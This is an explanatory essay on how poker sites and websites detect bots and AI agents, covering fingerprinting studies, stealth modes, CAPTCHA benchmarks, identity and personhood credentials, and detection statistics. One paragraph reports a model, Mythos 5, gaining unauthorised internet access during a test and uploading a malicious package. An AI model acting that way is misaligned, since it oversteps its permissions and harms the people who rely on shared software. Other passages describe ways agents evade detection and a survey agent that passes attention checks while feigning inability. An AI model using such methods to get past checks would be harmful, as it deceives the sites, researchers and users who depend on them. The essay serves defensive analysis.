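One site had banned the suspected player and confiscated $100,000 before anyone found MeshAgent. Reports of when this happened range from about one year to more than two years before the scandal broke. Patrick Leonard, a professional who represents the site, told other players that "we didn't know exactly what he was doing", but that he obviously had more information than his opponents. The site had detected the cheating from the play alone, and inspecting the victims' computers later revealed the method.

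### What a website can learn about a browser

A website has no client on the visitor's computer, but every visit supplies technical information before the visitor has clicked on anything.

| Layer | What the site receives | Possible sign of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Internet (IP) address | The address and the network it belongs to | A data centre, not a home or office |
| TLS handshake, which sets up the encrypted connection | The encryption methods that the visitor's software offers, and their order | A list typical of a programming tool, not a browser |
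| HTTP headers, short labels sent with each request | Browser name and version, preferred languages, reason for the request | No preferred language |
| Browser fingerprint | Screen size, fonts, number of processor cores and permissions, which a script in the page collects | A setting showing that a program controls the browser |

The last sign in the table is common in ordinary automation frameworks such as Playwright, Selenium and Puppeteer. A developer can change almost any one of these values, so detectors also check whether the values agree with each other.

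The browser's name, for example, appears in more than one place. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, found that the browser listed in one header of requests from AutoGen, an open-source agent framework, was usually Microsoft Edge. But in 93 per cent of its requests, another header listed headless Chrome, a version of Google's browser that runs without a visible window. The agent Browser Use didn't have this mismatch, but 89 per cent of its requests broke the researchers' rules for headers that state where a request came from and why. A request breaks one of these rules if it is for an image inside a page but is labelled as though no page had asked for it.

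Kang and colleagues also count a request to open a new page as a violation if it lacks the label for a user's click. Real browsers leave that label out when a script moves the visitor to another page, so a site that applied this rule by itself would flag some ordinary people.

### Two fingerprinting studies

Kang and colleagues ran six agents 30 times each on a website with seven pages of small tasks, such as filling in an email address or finding a button that appeared only when the mouse passed over it. The agents were AutoGen, Browser Use, Skyvern, and agents running on models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. For comparison, 30 people did the same tasks, and three traditional web crawlers made 30 visits each. The researchers then tested whether the classifier could identify the source of each visit.

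*On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) focuses on what a site can learn from a single request and does not study behaviour. The team built nine websites with different defences and one with none, and asked six agents to fill in a short form on each. They also sent older automation tools and visited the sites themselves, collecting 1,383 usable visits in all during January and February 2026.

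| Evidence available to the classifier | Accuracy, Fayolle and colleagues | Accuracy, Kang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| IP address and network | 59.6% | Not tested alone |
| TLS handshake | 45.4% | 76.7% |
| HTTP headers | Part of the browser fingerprint | 82.0% |
| Browser fingerprint | 93.1% | Not tested |
| Timing of requests | Not tested | 85.7% |
| Mouse, keyboard and page events | Not tested | 100% |
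| All the evidence in the study | 99.3% | 100% |

The columns aren't directly comparable, because the classifiers chose between different sets of visitors and Kang and colleagues counted some extra connection settings as part of the handshake. Their 100 per cent scores also leave out the crawlers, which produced no mouse or keyboard events. But in both studies, no network layer was enough on its own. For Fayolle and colleagues, the address and the handshake together reached 80.6 per cent, well above either one alone.

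The figures are much less informative about people. Fayolle and colleagues made all their human visits from two Linux laptops. Kang and colleagues had participants use the researchers' laptop so that the server would not record their own addresses. A classifier could therefore do well on "human" visits by recognising those computers. When Kang and colleagues removed the features most likely to identify a particular machine or network, the F1 score for recognising humans from the handshake fell from 0.97 to 0.84. The behavioural score stayed perfect, but it was based on only 30 people. A detector that wrongly flagged one person in 20 would have about a 21 per cent chance of making no mistakes among 30 people.

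A fingerprint may also reflect the computer an agent runs on more than the agent itself. Kang and colleagues found that the handshakes fell into two groups, which listed their encryption methods in different orders. They think the order depends on whether the processor has hardware for a common type of encryption. If so, moving an agent to a different server could change its group.

The results for OpenAI's agent support the same conclusion. Fayolle and colleagues tested the ChatGPT Agent product, which runs on OpenAI's own servers, and recognised it from its handshake every time. Kang and colleagues found the handshakes of the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agents so similar that their classifier never correctly identified Google's. They suggest that the three agents may share infrastructure. It seems more likely to me that the test set-up gave all three the same kind of browser, since each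 showed the same signs of headless Chrome.

Despite these limits, device evidence has the advantage of arriving earlier than mouse movements. After only three requests, Kang and colleagues' combined classifier had an F1 score above 0.6, relying mostly on the handshake and headers. That score is too low to justify blocking anyone, but it could help a site decide which visitors to check further, including those who load one page and leave.

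An agent that researchers can identify in a study may still get past a real site's defences. Fayolle and colleagues' classifier recognised every agent they tested, but two of them, OpenClaw and Claude for Chrome, got through all nine protected sites when they ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Stealth modes

Some agents come with a stealth mode that is supposed to hide automation. Fayolle and colleagues tested such modes in two products and found that the modes made the agent more conspicuous on several checks.

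Browser Use normally sends its cloud visits through home internet connections in the United States. A commercial reputation service flagged 2 per cent of the IP addresses used for these visits as abusive. In stealth mode, the visits came straight from data centres, and the service flagged 98 per cent. Google's reCAPTCHA v3 and Cloudflare's free bot protection let the ordinary visits through but stopped the stealth visits. The researchers don't know whether the company meant to send stealth visits from data centres or made a configuration error, which it could correct quickly.

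Crawl4AI, a tool for collecting web pages, made more basic mistakes. Its stealth mode reported its permission to show notifications as "default", which is not a standard value. It also named outside websites that had supposedly referred the visitor. Stealth visits failed reCAPTCHA v3 and Cloudflare's Turnstile, which ordinary visits had passed. But they passed Cloudflare's free bot protection, which had stopped the ordinary visits. Crawl4AI's "undetected browser" mode failed only reCAPTCHA among those three.

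Stealth features can backfire because each false value they supply has to agree with every other value the site can check, while an unmodified browser's values already agree. But two products are not enough to show that disguises usually fail. OpenClaw's source code also mentions stealth features, and OpenClaw passed every defence in the study.

### Agents in the user's own browser

An agent that runs in a real person's browser doesn't have to fake its device or software. Claude for Chrome is an extension that a user adds to an ordinary copy of Chrome. Its visits come from the user's home IP address, with the user's fonts, screen and processor. In Fayolle and colleagues' tests, its handshakes matched those of Chrome operated by a person. It can also use the cookies already stored in the browser, so a shop may recognize it as a longtime customer.

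With only the address and handshake, the classifier recognised the cloud agents perfectly but confused the local ones. Adding the browser fingerprint separated Claude for Chrome from the human visits, but this result may not hold for real customers. All the local visits came from the same two laptops, so the classifier may have learned incidental details of the test, such as window size. Real customers differ in many such details whether or not they use an agent.

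The site must then rely on behavioural signals, such as the missing mouse trails reported in *FP-Agent*, or on agents identifying themselves. ChatGPT Agent does this by adding a cryptographic signature to its requests.

A person can also share the browser with the agent, for example by choosing a lamp and then leaving the agent to fill in the delivery form. Both use the same device, so a shop that blocks the device also loses the customer.

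### Remote attestation

Device inspection has the same basic weakness in poker and web browsing: the owner can change what the device reports. Remote attestation tries to fix this by using hardware to provide evidence of which software the device is running. The manufacturer builds a secret key into a chip that is designed never to reveal it. As the device starts, the chip records a short code for each important piece of software, and the code changes if the software does. To check the device, a site sends it a random number. The chip signs the number together with its record, and the site checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate. The random number prevents anyone from reusing an old answer.

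A poker site could use attestation to check that nobody had altered its client. To catch a tampered Jurojin update, it would also need an approved code for every version of every other program on the computer, which would be far more intrusive.

A permanent key threatens privacy because it can identify a device on every site it visits. Fayolle and colleagues expect websites to rely more on hardware-backed signals such as Private Access Tokens, which are designed to avoid this. The device proves to an intermediary that it qualifies and receives a token, which the site can check without learning which device it came from. Somebody still has to decide which devices qualify for a token.

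The main harm to open computing comes from that decision. A site could turn away people who have done nothing wrong because they use a browser with few users, an old phone with a replacement operating system, or a version of Linux they built themselves. In 2023 Google proposed Web Environment Integrity, an attestation system for websites, and dropped it later that year after strong objections of this kind.

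Attestation would still not prove that a person is in control. An approved browser on an approved laptop can run an AI agent, and a poker player with an approved client can still get advice from a second computer. The operator of a bot farm can also buy genuine phones. If each account needs its own phone, attestation makes a large farm more expensive, but the operator can afford to continue if each account earns more than the price of a phone.

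## Puzzles, video checks and proof of identity

The methods described so far work without the player's cooperation. A site can also ask players to prove they are human or confirm their identity, for instance by solving a puzzle or sending a photo of a passport. But a person can provide any of these proofs for a program.

| Check | What passing it shows | How long the proof lasts | How a person can pass it for a program |
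|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzle (CAPTCHA) | Someone or something solved it | Seconds | Solve it, then let the program play |
| Video of a playing session | A person was at the controls | As long as the video | Click the moves that a program recommends |
| Identity document | The papers belong to a real person | The moment the account opens | Sell or lend the papers |
| Face check at sign-in | The account's owner was at the camera | The moment of the check | Sign in, then hand over to the program |
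| Personhood credential | The holder's device carries proof that a real person enrolled | Until the credential expires | Lend the device |

### Puzzles at the table

A CAPTCHA is a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. *Explaining CAPTCHA* (Rijo, 2026) calls the premise economic, because the task takes a person very little effort but becomes expensive for anyone who registers accounts or submits forms at machine speed.

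A poker bot needs only one account and can then play for months, so a puzzle at registration barely affects it. PokerBROS, an app on which clubs run their own games, put the puzzle at the table instead, according to Card Player's *PokerBROS Introduces New Anti-Bot Feature*. If the club turns the feature on, a player who clicks on an empty seat sees a tilted photo and has 15 seconds to level it with a slider. Each photo allows three attempts, and a player who fails on three photos can't join the table. In cash games, the puzzle also appears at random during play, and a player who fails loses the seat. In tournaments, failure only alerts the company's integrity team, presumably because removing players would cost them their entry fee.

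Allowing nine attempts is generous. If the app accepts any angle within 5 degrees of level (10 degrees out of 360), a program that tried three different angles at random on each of the three photos would get a seat about 23 per cent of the time. PokerBROS could allow fewer attempts, but more honest players would lose their seats.

Programs can do much better than guessing. *An AI CAPTCHA solver talked itself out of the right answer* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a similar puzzle, in which the visitor turns the middle of a photo until it matches the ring around it. Two researchers at Bern University of Applied Sciences wrote an ordinary script that solved all ten test puzzles in 0.006 seconds each. Gemini 3.1 Pro took 67 seconds and solved seven. GPT-4o and Grok each solved one, which is about what guessing would achieve with eight possible answers per puzzle.

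A 15-second limit would therefore have stopped Gemini but not the script, and a poker bot, like the script, is a specialised program. PokerBROS's photos may be harder because they have no ring to match, so a program has to recognise which way up the scene goes, but that is an ordinary image-recognition task.

The random repeats are the more useful part of the design because they test the account during play. But if a person supervising 20 bots solved one 15-second puzzle an hour for each, the puzzles would take only five minutes of that hour.

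Other poker companies imposed heavier penalties for failing their tests. The iPoker network said it was freezing accounts that failed its "bot" tests, according to GosuGamers' *iPoker releases additional statement to players regarding bot inquiries*.

### Video, documents and faces

In 2016, PokerStars asked the holders of some suspicious accounts to send video proof that they were human, Card Player reported. The Omaha bot ring had come to light the year before.

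A video of someone playing is stronger evidence than a solved puzzle because it can cover a whole session. The site can also compare that session with the account's history. An hour at four tables might produce 300 hands, which is too few to compare most playing statistics but enough to compare response times and clicks. If the account normally plays eight tables without a pause but the person in the video struggles with two, the site has reason to suspect that a bot or another person usually plays on the account.

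But the video can't show who played in earlier months. It also does little against real-time assistance, since a player who copies a solver's advice from a second screen off camera looks like any other player.

Document checks verify who a customer is, not whether a person is playing. Jumio (2013), an identity verification company, announced in November 2013 that PokerStars had built Jumio's system into its poker software, starting in Italy. Customers could upload an identity document or hold it up to a webcam. Jumio's press release mentions underage players and cybercriminals but not bots. Such checks do make multi-accounting harder, since someone like Darren Woods would have needed a convincing set of papers for each of his 50 accounts.

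In January 2020 Rob Yong, a partner in the poker site partypoker, suggested checking players' faces as well. He wanted a scan at every sign-in and random scans in high-stakes cash games and the later stages of tournaments. Card Player's *Online Poker Partner Rob Yong Polls Public On New Security Measure* (2020) reports that 84.6 per cent of the 5,460 voters in his Twitter poll supported the idea. Most of them were probably keen players who followed Yong, so the poll is weak evidence of what casual customers thought.

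Faraz Jaka, a professional player, thought that face scans might put newcomers off. Another professional, Dylan Linde, worried that a technical failure could throw someone out of a tournament. Yong replied that he used the same technology in another business and found it more reliable than signing in manually. He said that players without a webcam would not be able to sign in.

Yong thought bots were "pretty easy to catch", but his main complaint was that their operators then just opened or bought another account. He also wanted to stop "ghosting", in which a stronger player takes over someone's account late in a tournament, when more money is at stake. A face scan at the final table prevents this only if the account's owner is somewhere else, because an owner in the same room can look into the camera and then let the stronger player continue.

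### Bought and borrowed identities

An identity check shows who opened an account, not who or what is playing. PokerStars already knew Mazur by name when it suspended him, and his passport would have matched his account. *Poker Integrity*, a page by GeoComply, a company that sells location and device checks, makes the same point about gambling companies' "know your customer" (KYC) identity checks. They establish who someone claims to be, but not "what they're running during gameplay".

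Bot farms can use this gap on a large scale, judging by 44 gigabytes of files that leaked in August 2020. The details are from *Worried a poker bot farm is hiding on your iGaming site?* by SEON, which sells fraud detection and so has a reason to stress the danger. By its account, the farm found real people willing to sell their accounts and personal information, including passport photos, proof of address and bank statements. It then opened new accounts in their names. Each account ran on its own simulated computer, with a connection that appeared to come from near the real person's home. An employee came in every working day to start the programs and check that they ran properly.

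SEON counted 60,000 sessions at 50 poker sites, $3 million in winnings and $675,000 in rakeback, a partial refund of the rake. The leaked files covered only a fraction of the operation.

A document check offers little protection here because the documents are genuine and describe a real person. A face check at every sign-in would have been a bigger obstacle, because the farm could store a passport photo indefinitely but would have had to reach the real person each time. The farm might have been able to afford this. Its income works out at about $61 a session, so paying the person $5 each time to look into a camera would have left more than nine-tenths of that, before other costs. Keeping hundreds of people available during working hours may well have been harder than paying them.

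SEON argues that its product could have exposed the farm, because many of the accounts had similar email addresses and the bots ran during office hours from Monday to Friday. Such patterns are easy to find once a farm has been identified. SEON doesn't say how many honest customers share them, and many people have an email address made of their name and a few digits.

### The cost to honest players

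Identity checks also create a store of documents that somebody has to protect. In *Hacking ClubWPT Gold*, Curry describes how he and his colleagues got into a test version of a poker site's back office using the password "123456", with no second login step. Staff tools in the system could retrieve any player's identity records, though the test version contained only dummy accounts. A break-in at a live system with the same tools could expose every customer's documents, which would be useful to a bot farm.

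Some people can't complete the checks. A blind player can't level a photo, and 15 seconds may be too short for someone with a tremor. Others lack a passport or a webcam. In poker the harm is limited, since nobody needs to play. The harm is more serious when a website requires the same checks for a medical appointment or a benefits claim.

Some people also oppose face recognition on principle. In late 2019, Australia's Department of Home Affairs considered making it compulsory for online gambling, and privacy advocates objected, according to Card Player.

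### CAPTCHAs and AI agents

Reports from September 2026 on whether AI agents can solve CAPTCHAs seem to contradict each other. In *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?*, Schneier (2026) mentions unofficial reports that GPT-6 Astra had finished all 48 levels of "I'm Not a Robot", a browser game of increasingly difficult CAPTCHAs. He contrasts this with one of Anthropic's most powerful models, which had trouble with a single puzzle.

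That model, Mythos 5, gained unauthorised access to the internet during a cybersecurity test and tried to register an account with PyPI, an online index of Python software (Capelouto, 2026, *AI agents hate CAPTCHA, too*). To register, it had to pick out the shape that didn't match the others, but it went over the same images so many times that the puzzle expired and it had to start again. The CAPTCHA apparently only delayed the model, because according to Anthropic's own assessment of the incidents, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

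Larger tests help explain why a model can do well on one puzzle and poorly on another. Song, Su and colleagues (2026) gave eight models ten kinds of CAPTCHA in *HLL*, then repeated some under harder conditions. In the strictest version, a correct answer counted only if the model's clicks and drags were consistent with having solved the puzzle. A slider, for example, had to move along a continuous path.

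| Model | Clean page, ten kinds | Page with distractions, ten kinds | Harder puzzles, five kinds | Answer and process checked, eight kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% | 79% | 62% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% | 66% | 24% | 45% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70% | 70% | 37% | 26% |
| Grok 4 | 58% | 49% | 9% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35% | 26% | 6% | 5% |

Distorted text, the original form of CAPTCHA, no longer separates people from programs. All five of these models read it correctly at least 97 per cent of the time. Models below the top of the ranking often identified the right target but clicked slightly off it. According to Pogorelec, the Bern researchers found the same problem. One model correctly described the target as a cyan ring in the lower centre of the screen but couldn't give coordinates accurate enough to click it.

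The process check lowered the best model's score more than any other's. On the same eight kinds of puzzle, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 88 per cent when only the answer counted and 24 per cent when the process counted too. This means that much of the protection comes from behavioural signals rather than the puzzle, and those signals mostly catch unpolished tools. Song and colleagues note that their checks don't reproduce everything a real website uses.

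A website that relies on the puzzle alone has a weaker defense against agents. The puzzles in the Bern study come from sites that avoid JavaScript because their visitors turn it off to prevent tracking. Without JavaScript, those sites can't record mouse movements, which is the part of the CAPTCHA that works best against agents.

*CaptchaArena* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compared how well models and people solve puzzles. Two people solved 94 per cent of 4,000 puzzles of 20 kinds. Three commercial models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4) solved between 49 and 69 per cent. A much smaller model that the researchers had trained on such puzzles solved 72 per cent, so an operator doesn't need an expensive model.

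An earlier version of the small model solved 70.5 per cent of the puzzles on one try and 86 per cent within five. If its tries had been independent, it would have solved 99.8 per cent within five, so it must have kept failing on the same puzzles. Four of the 20 kinds of puzzle accounted for three-fifths of the gap between its score and the human score. A site could use only those four kinds, but developers could then concentrate their training on them. People also failed 6 per cent of the puzzles, and harder puzzles would probably shut out more people.

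All these models are older than GPT-6 Astra, so their scores probably understate what agents could do by late 2026. Agents can also use specialised programs. When the Bern researchers let the models call their script, GPT-4o and Grok improved from 10% correct to 100%. Gemini sometimes didn't use the script's answer, which lowered its score by a fifth.

General tests of web agents don't help much here because they usually leave out websites with CAPTCHAs, as *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025) notes. In everyday use, a shopping agent may not need to solve the puzzle, because it can pause, let its user solve it and then carry on. The CAPTCHA then shows only that a person was available for ten seconds, just as it does when a bot farm's employee solves one.

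### Attention checks in surveys

Survey researchers use a kind of puzzle called an attention check to catch people who click without reading. It might tell the respondent to choose "strongly disagree" on a particular line. A language model processes every line, so there is no reason to expect it to fail.

The political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI agent that answered questionnaires as an invented person with a given age, education and background. It kept a record of its earlier answers so that it wouldn't contradict itself. *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research*, his 2025 paper in the journal PNAS, reports that the agent passed 99.8 per cent of 6,000 attention checks.

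Westwood also tested his agent with tasks that a language model can do and most people can't. A program fails such a test by completing the task. His agent generally answered like someone who couldn't do it.

A small number of fake responses can change a poll's result. Westwood calculated that in seven national polls before the 2024 US election, 10 to 52 would have been enough to change which candidate was ahead. Each fake response would have cost about five cents. A result is easiest to change in a close race, where a handful of real respondents could also change it.

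The study shows that an agent can pass attention checks, but it doesn't measure how many answers in existing surveys come from agents. Defences that compare respondents with one another may still work, since attention checks don't do this.

A survey company could also check identities when it recruits people. This would stop one operator from inventing 52 respondents, but not 52 real panel members from each letting an agent fill in the questionnaire to collect the payment. The bot farm exploited the same gap, except that here the account owners have a reason to use the program themselves.

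### Personhood credentials

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a credential that proves its holder is a real person without revealing who they are. The two main requirements are that an issuer gives each person at most one credential, and that nobody can link a person's activity across sites, even if the sites and the issuer share their records.

Such a system could work as follows:

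1. A person enrols with an issuer, such as a government office. The issuer checks that the person is real and doesn't already have a credential.
2. The person's phone creates a secret number. The issuer signs it in a sealed form, without seeing the number itself.
3. When a website asks for proof, the phone demonstrates that it holds a number with a valid signature, but reveals neither the number nor the signature. Cryptographers call this a zero-knowledge proof.
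4. The phone also sends the website a pseudonym, which it calculates from the secret number and the website's name:

pseudonym = F(secret number, name of the website)

F is a function that is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. A person always gets the same pseudonym on a given website, so the site can spot a second account. The person gets a different pseudonym on another website, and nobody can tell by comparing the two that they belong to the same person.

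This would address Yong's complaint about closed accounts. When a poker site bans a pseudonym, it also bans the person behind it, because that person can't get another pseudonym from the same issuer. But if the site accepts credentials from five issuers, one person might be able to open five accounts.

The privacy protection also makes it harder for poker sites to help each other catch farms. One site can in principle warn the others about a name on an ordinary document, but an unlinkable credential gives it nothing useful to share. The farm in the 2020 leak played at 50 sites. With unlinkable credentials, a farm could use each person's credential at all 50 and lose access one site at a time.

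Someone who would sell a bot farm a copy of their passport might also lend it the phone that holds their credential. The issuer can make lending less attractive by requiring people to renew the credential in person, or to confirm each use with their fingerprint or face on the phone. But the owner can still unlock the phone and let an AI agent take over, as an honest user of a shopping agent may do. The credential helps against fake accounts by limiting how many accounts each person can have, but a poker site can't use it to determine who is playing.

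### World ID in 2026

World, a project that OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman co-founded, offers a credential of this kind. Its Orb, a sphere, photographs a person's face and irises to confirm that they are a unique human, according to Torpey's *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes* (2026). The person then receives a World ID. EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026) explains that by October 2026 people in more than 150 countries could download the app but still had to visit an Orb to get its "proof of human".

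On 18 October 2026, World ID became available to Zoom's business customers, letting people on video calls prove they aren't deepfakes. World offers to install Orbs in clients' offices. The list of first partners is weaker evidence of demand than it looks because, as Torpey points out, Pantera Capital and Bain Capital's cryptocurrency arm had both bought World's own token. Singal (2026) reports in *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* that World also launched tools for banks, which combine the credential with a check that a live person is on camera.

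World ID has the same limit on a video call as PokerStars' video checks. The right person may be on camera but reading out answers that a language model wrote.

Enrolment by iris scan becomes more error-prone as more people join, because the system has to compare each newcomer with everyone already enrolled to make sure nobody enrols twice. Suppose two strangers' irises match by mistake once in a trillion comparisons. With 10 million people enrolled, the system would wrongly turn away one newcomer in 100,000. With a billion enrolled, it would turn away one in 1,000, which at that rate is a million of the next billion people. Those people would need some way to appeal, although the system is meant to hold as little information about them as possible.

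Other people will live too far from an Orb or won't want a company to scan their eyes. A poker player who objects can play elsewhere, but an employee whose company requires World ID for meetings has less choice. Accepting several issuers would help, since someone who refuses an iris scan could use a government's credential instead. But a determined cheat could then get an account through each issuer.

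In July 2026, Cloudflare announced a plan with the makers of Firefox, Chrome and Edge for a common standard that would let a browser show that a visit isn't malicious without giving up the visitor's privacy, according to Luis A. (2026), in *Cloudflare, Chrome, Firefox y Edge acabarán con los CAPTCHAs*. Showing that a visit isn't malicious doesn't show that a person made it, since the plan allows for AI agents that legitimately act for someone. Even if the plan works, a site that needs human visitors, such as a poker room or a survey, may have to ask for further proof.

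### Agent credentials

An AI agent can also use a cryptographic signature, called an agent credential, to prove that it is an agent and identify its operator. Web Bot Auth, a proposed standard that Cloudflare supports, uses a pair of keys. The operator keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key on its website. Only the holder of the private key can produce a signature, which anyone can check with the public key.

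Each time the agent requests a page, its software signs a short message that includes the website's name, the current time and the signature's expiry time. The software sends the signature with the request, along with the address of the operator's published keys. The website looks up the public key and checks the signature. Because the message names the website, nobody can reuse the signature at a different site, and the expiry time limits how long anyone could reuse it at the same one.

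A signature identifies an agent much more reliably than the browser name in a request's headers, which any program can copy. Checking signatures also takes far less effort than studying mouse movements, and it produces no false positives among people who navigate by keyboard, because a person's browser doesn't sign anything. But a valid signature shows only which company's key signed the request. It doesn't show what the user asked for or whether the visit is harmless, and the site still has to decide which declared agents to admit.

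Signing is voluntary, so a missing signature doesn't show whether a visitor is a human or an agent. Nearly all human visitors arrive without one, and so does any agent whose operator wants to hide it. The system can therefore identify only agents whose operators are willing to disclose them. A poker bot's operator would gain nothing by signing, because the site would close the account.

Even honest operators may hesitate to declare their agents if doing so mainly gets the agents blocked. In Wang and colleagues' test, Manus was the only agent that Cloudflare fully blocked, probably because it identified itself. Websites would have to offer signed agents something in return, such as access without CAPTCHAs.

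An agent credential and a personhood credential could also work together. World has outlined checks for agents that act on a person's behalf, according to EconoTimes. A shop that receives 200 orders for the same kettle from the same popular assistant could then ask each agent to prove that it acts for a different person. If the proofs carried 200 different pseudonyms, the shop would know that the orders didn't come from one customer using 200 invented names. The agents' behaviour and signatures couldn't have shown this. An operator could still rent 200 people's credentials, just as the bot farm bought people's identity papers, but it would have to pay for each one, which would rarely be worthwhile for a kettle.

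## How many bots are caught and how many people are wrongly accused

Every detection method misses some bots and flags some people. To judge a site's detection as a whole, an outsider needs to know its recall (the share of bots it catches) and its false-positive rate (the share of honest players it wrongly flags). Most figures that poker sites have published measure something else.

### The sites' own figures

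The best-known figures come from PokerStars, which told Pennsylvania's gambling regulator in August 2018 that its own systems detected 88.96 per cent of "all bots" and that its "proactive alerts" identified 89.9 per cent of collusion cases, Card Player reported. It had 65 employees monitoring the games, and 1.86 million people had played for real money in the second quarter of that year, or about 28,600 per employee.

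PokerStars' figure of 88.96 per cent is probably the share of closed accounts that were found by the site's own tools rather than through player reports. Taken literally, it would be the share of all bots that the site caught, but PokerStars could calculate that only if it knew how many bots it had missed.

Microgaming, which ran a network of poker sites, published this ratio for every month from January 2016 to August 2019. Over the whole period, it was 97.97 per cent for bots and 98.16 per cent for locked accounts of every kind. In a typical month, the network investigated 7.43 per cent of its active real-money players and locked the accounts of 1.25 per cent.

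About one investigation in six led to a locked account, but the share varied widely. It was more than one in four in January 2016 and about one in 40 in February 2019, when the network investigated 17 per cent of its players. Either there were fewer cheats left to find or the network had begun to investigate people on weaker grounds. Microgaming said its undercover investigators had seen cheats advise one another to avoid the network, which supports the first explanation.

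Other sites have published only totals. In April 2019 partypoker said it had removed 277 bot accounts and redistributed $735,000 to players, according to the trade publication Payment Expert. 888poker (2024) announced that it blocked 161 accounts in 2023 for using bots or real-time assistance (RTA) and recovered $362,893 for 4,068 players, or about $89 each. Its head of poker, Matan Krakow, told Gaming Intelligence that players' reports were an important source of information.

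These totals don't show which site is safer. The 277 accounts may have included nearly all of partypoker's bots or only a tenth of them, and some may have belonged to honest people. Microgaming argued that a site that seizes a lot of money to refund players has probably been slow to catch cheats, because cheats who expect to lose their accounts withdraw their winnings quickly.

### The proactive detection ratio

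If a site has 100 bots, and its tools catch 40 and a player report exposes one more, its proactive detection ratio is 40 ÷ 41, or 98 per cent. But its recall is only 41 per cent, and 59 bots are still playing. If the site had ignored the report, its ratio would have risen to 100 per cent and its recall would have fallen to 40 per cent.

Microgaming's ratio for bots was 100 per cent in 37 of the 44 months. In August 2018 it fell to 89 per cent, because player reports helped the network catch a large bot ring. The network refunded €318,784 that month, or 29 per cent of its refunds over the whole period. The ratio had still been 100 per cent in July, when at least part of the ring was presumably already playing, because bots that the network's tools missed lowered the ratio only once they were caught.

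The proactive ratio also depends on how much work players are willing to do. *WPT Global Poker Bot Controversy* (Brzozowski, 2025) describes a forum user who spent four months identifying more than 130 suspected bots at one site. The site eventually banned many of them and paid him about $3.85 per bot. If he had given up after a week, the site could have reported a higher ratio even with more bots at its tables.

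### Estimating how many bots escaped

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them and putting them back. If a quarter of the fish in a second catch have marks, the first catch probably contained about a quarter of the lake's fish. This method, called capture-recapture, also works for two lists of bots:

estimated total = bots found by tools × bots found by reports ÷ bots found by both

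Suppose a site's tools find 400 bots and players correctly report 100, of which 80 are also on the tools' list. The tools have found 80 per cent of the bots that players reported. If they have found the same share of all bots, the estimated total is 400 ÷ 0.8 = 500. The two lists together contain 420 bots, which leaves about 80 that nobody has caught.

The calculation assumes that the two lists are independent, meaning that players are equally likely to report a bot whether or not the tools catch it. This is doubtful, because crude bots are easier for both the tools and the players to spot. The site in the example might have another 500 bots that play well enough to escape both. The lists would look the same, but the true total would be 1,000. The estimate can also be too high if the tools close accounts before players have a chance to report them, because this reduces the overlap between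 the lists.

Britain's Gambling Commission advises operators to record whether a customer's contact prompted an investigation and how the investigation ended. To use capture-recapture, a site would also have to count reports about accounts that its tools had already flagged.

Chess.com, a large online chess site, has tried to estimate cheating without relying on the number of cheats it catches. *Fair Play Team Estimates Cheating Rate In Titled Tuesday* describes a statistical model that looks for players who do better than expected in a weekly tournament for titled players. Some honest players do so by luck, but if more players do so than luck should produce, that is a sign of cheating. Over a year, 674 players overperformed at least once, and the site later closed the accounts of 3.6 per cent of them (about 24 people) for cheating in the tournament. It closed the accounts of 0.7 per cent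 (about 26 people) of the 3,666 players who had never overperformed for the same reason. Overperformance alone would therefore have missed about half of the cheats the site eventually caught.

### Two disputed lists of bots

Capture-recapture also requires someone to decide which reports are correct. In 2024 a forum user accused a bot farm of taking nearly $10 million from players at Americas Cardroom, now called ACR Poker. According to Pokerrrr (2024), a poker app's website, chief executive Phil Nagy replied that his security team had already reviewed all 368 players named in the report and cleared over half of them. He said many of the accounts had closed before the report arrived.

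If the site was right, fewer than half of the accused accounts were bots, but if the accuser was right about all of them, the site examined and cleared at least 185 bots. We can't tell from Nagy's statement how many of the cleared accounts were bots, because each may have been run by an honest player or by a bot that the site failed to recognise.

The professional player Chris Moneymaker then offered $100,000 and a job to the first person whose bot could play 5,000 hands on the site without being caught. This is a sensible way to test recall, because the person running the bot knows for certain that the account is a bot. But one bot is a very small sample, and 5,000 hands may be too few for a site that relies on long records, so the site might fail the test and still catch most bots within two months.

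QQPK banned 724 accounts in October 2026. A forum group flagged 2,587 accounts on the site, and the anonymous analyst named 11,469. If the analyst's list were exactly right, and the site and the forum group had each found a random sample of the bots on it, about 163 accounts should appear on both the site's list and the forum group's (724 × 2,587 ÷ 11,469). A much larger overlap would suggest either that there were fewer bots in total or that both investigations found the most obvious ones.

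To test for false positives, the analyst also ran the same filters on a similarly sized database of PokerStars tournaments and found no matches, according to *QQPK Poker Bot Claims*. Much looser filters picked out three players, who looked like ordinary amateurs. This is better evidence that the flagged QQPK accounts were bots than the length of the list, though honest QQPK customers, mostly from Asian markets, may play differently from PokerStars customers. Hundreds of the flagged accounts also had names built from identical templates, which a difference in playing style wouldn't explain.

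### Why a 95 per cent detector can be wrong most of the time

A detector that rarely makes mistakes about individual people can still accuse more people than bots if people far outnumber bots. Suppose a site has 100,000 accounts, of which 500 are bots. Its detector has 95 per cent recall and a 1 per cent false-positive rate, so it flags 475 bots and 995 of the 99,500 people. Its precision is 475 ÷ 1,470, or 32 per cent, which means about two-thirds of the accounts it flags belong to people.

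| False-positive rate | Bots flagged | People flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 475 | 995 | 32% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 475 | about 100 | 83% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 475 | about 10 | 98% |

Repeating the test flags more honest players. If a site runs the first detector every month, and the monthly results are independent, it will flag about 11 per cent of honest players at least once in a year.

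Laboratory studies such as Kang and colleagues' study of 30 people are too small to measure the rates in the lower rows. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a detector wrongly flags fewer than one person in 10,000, a study would need to test about 30,000 people without wrongly flagging anyone.

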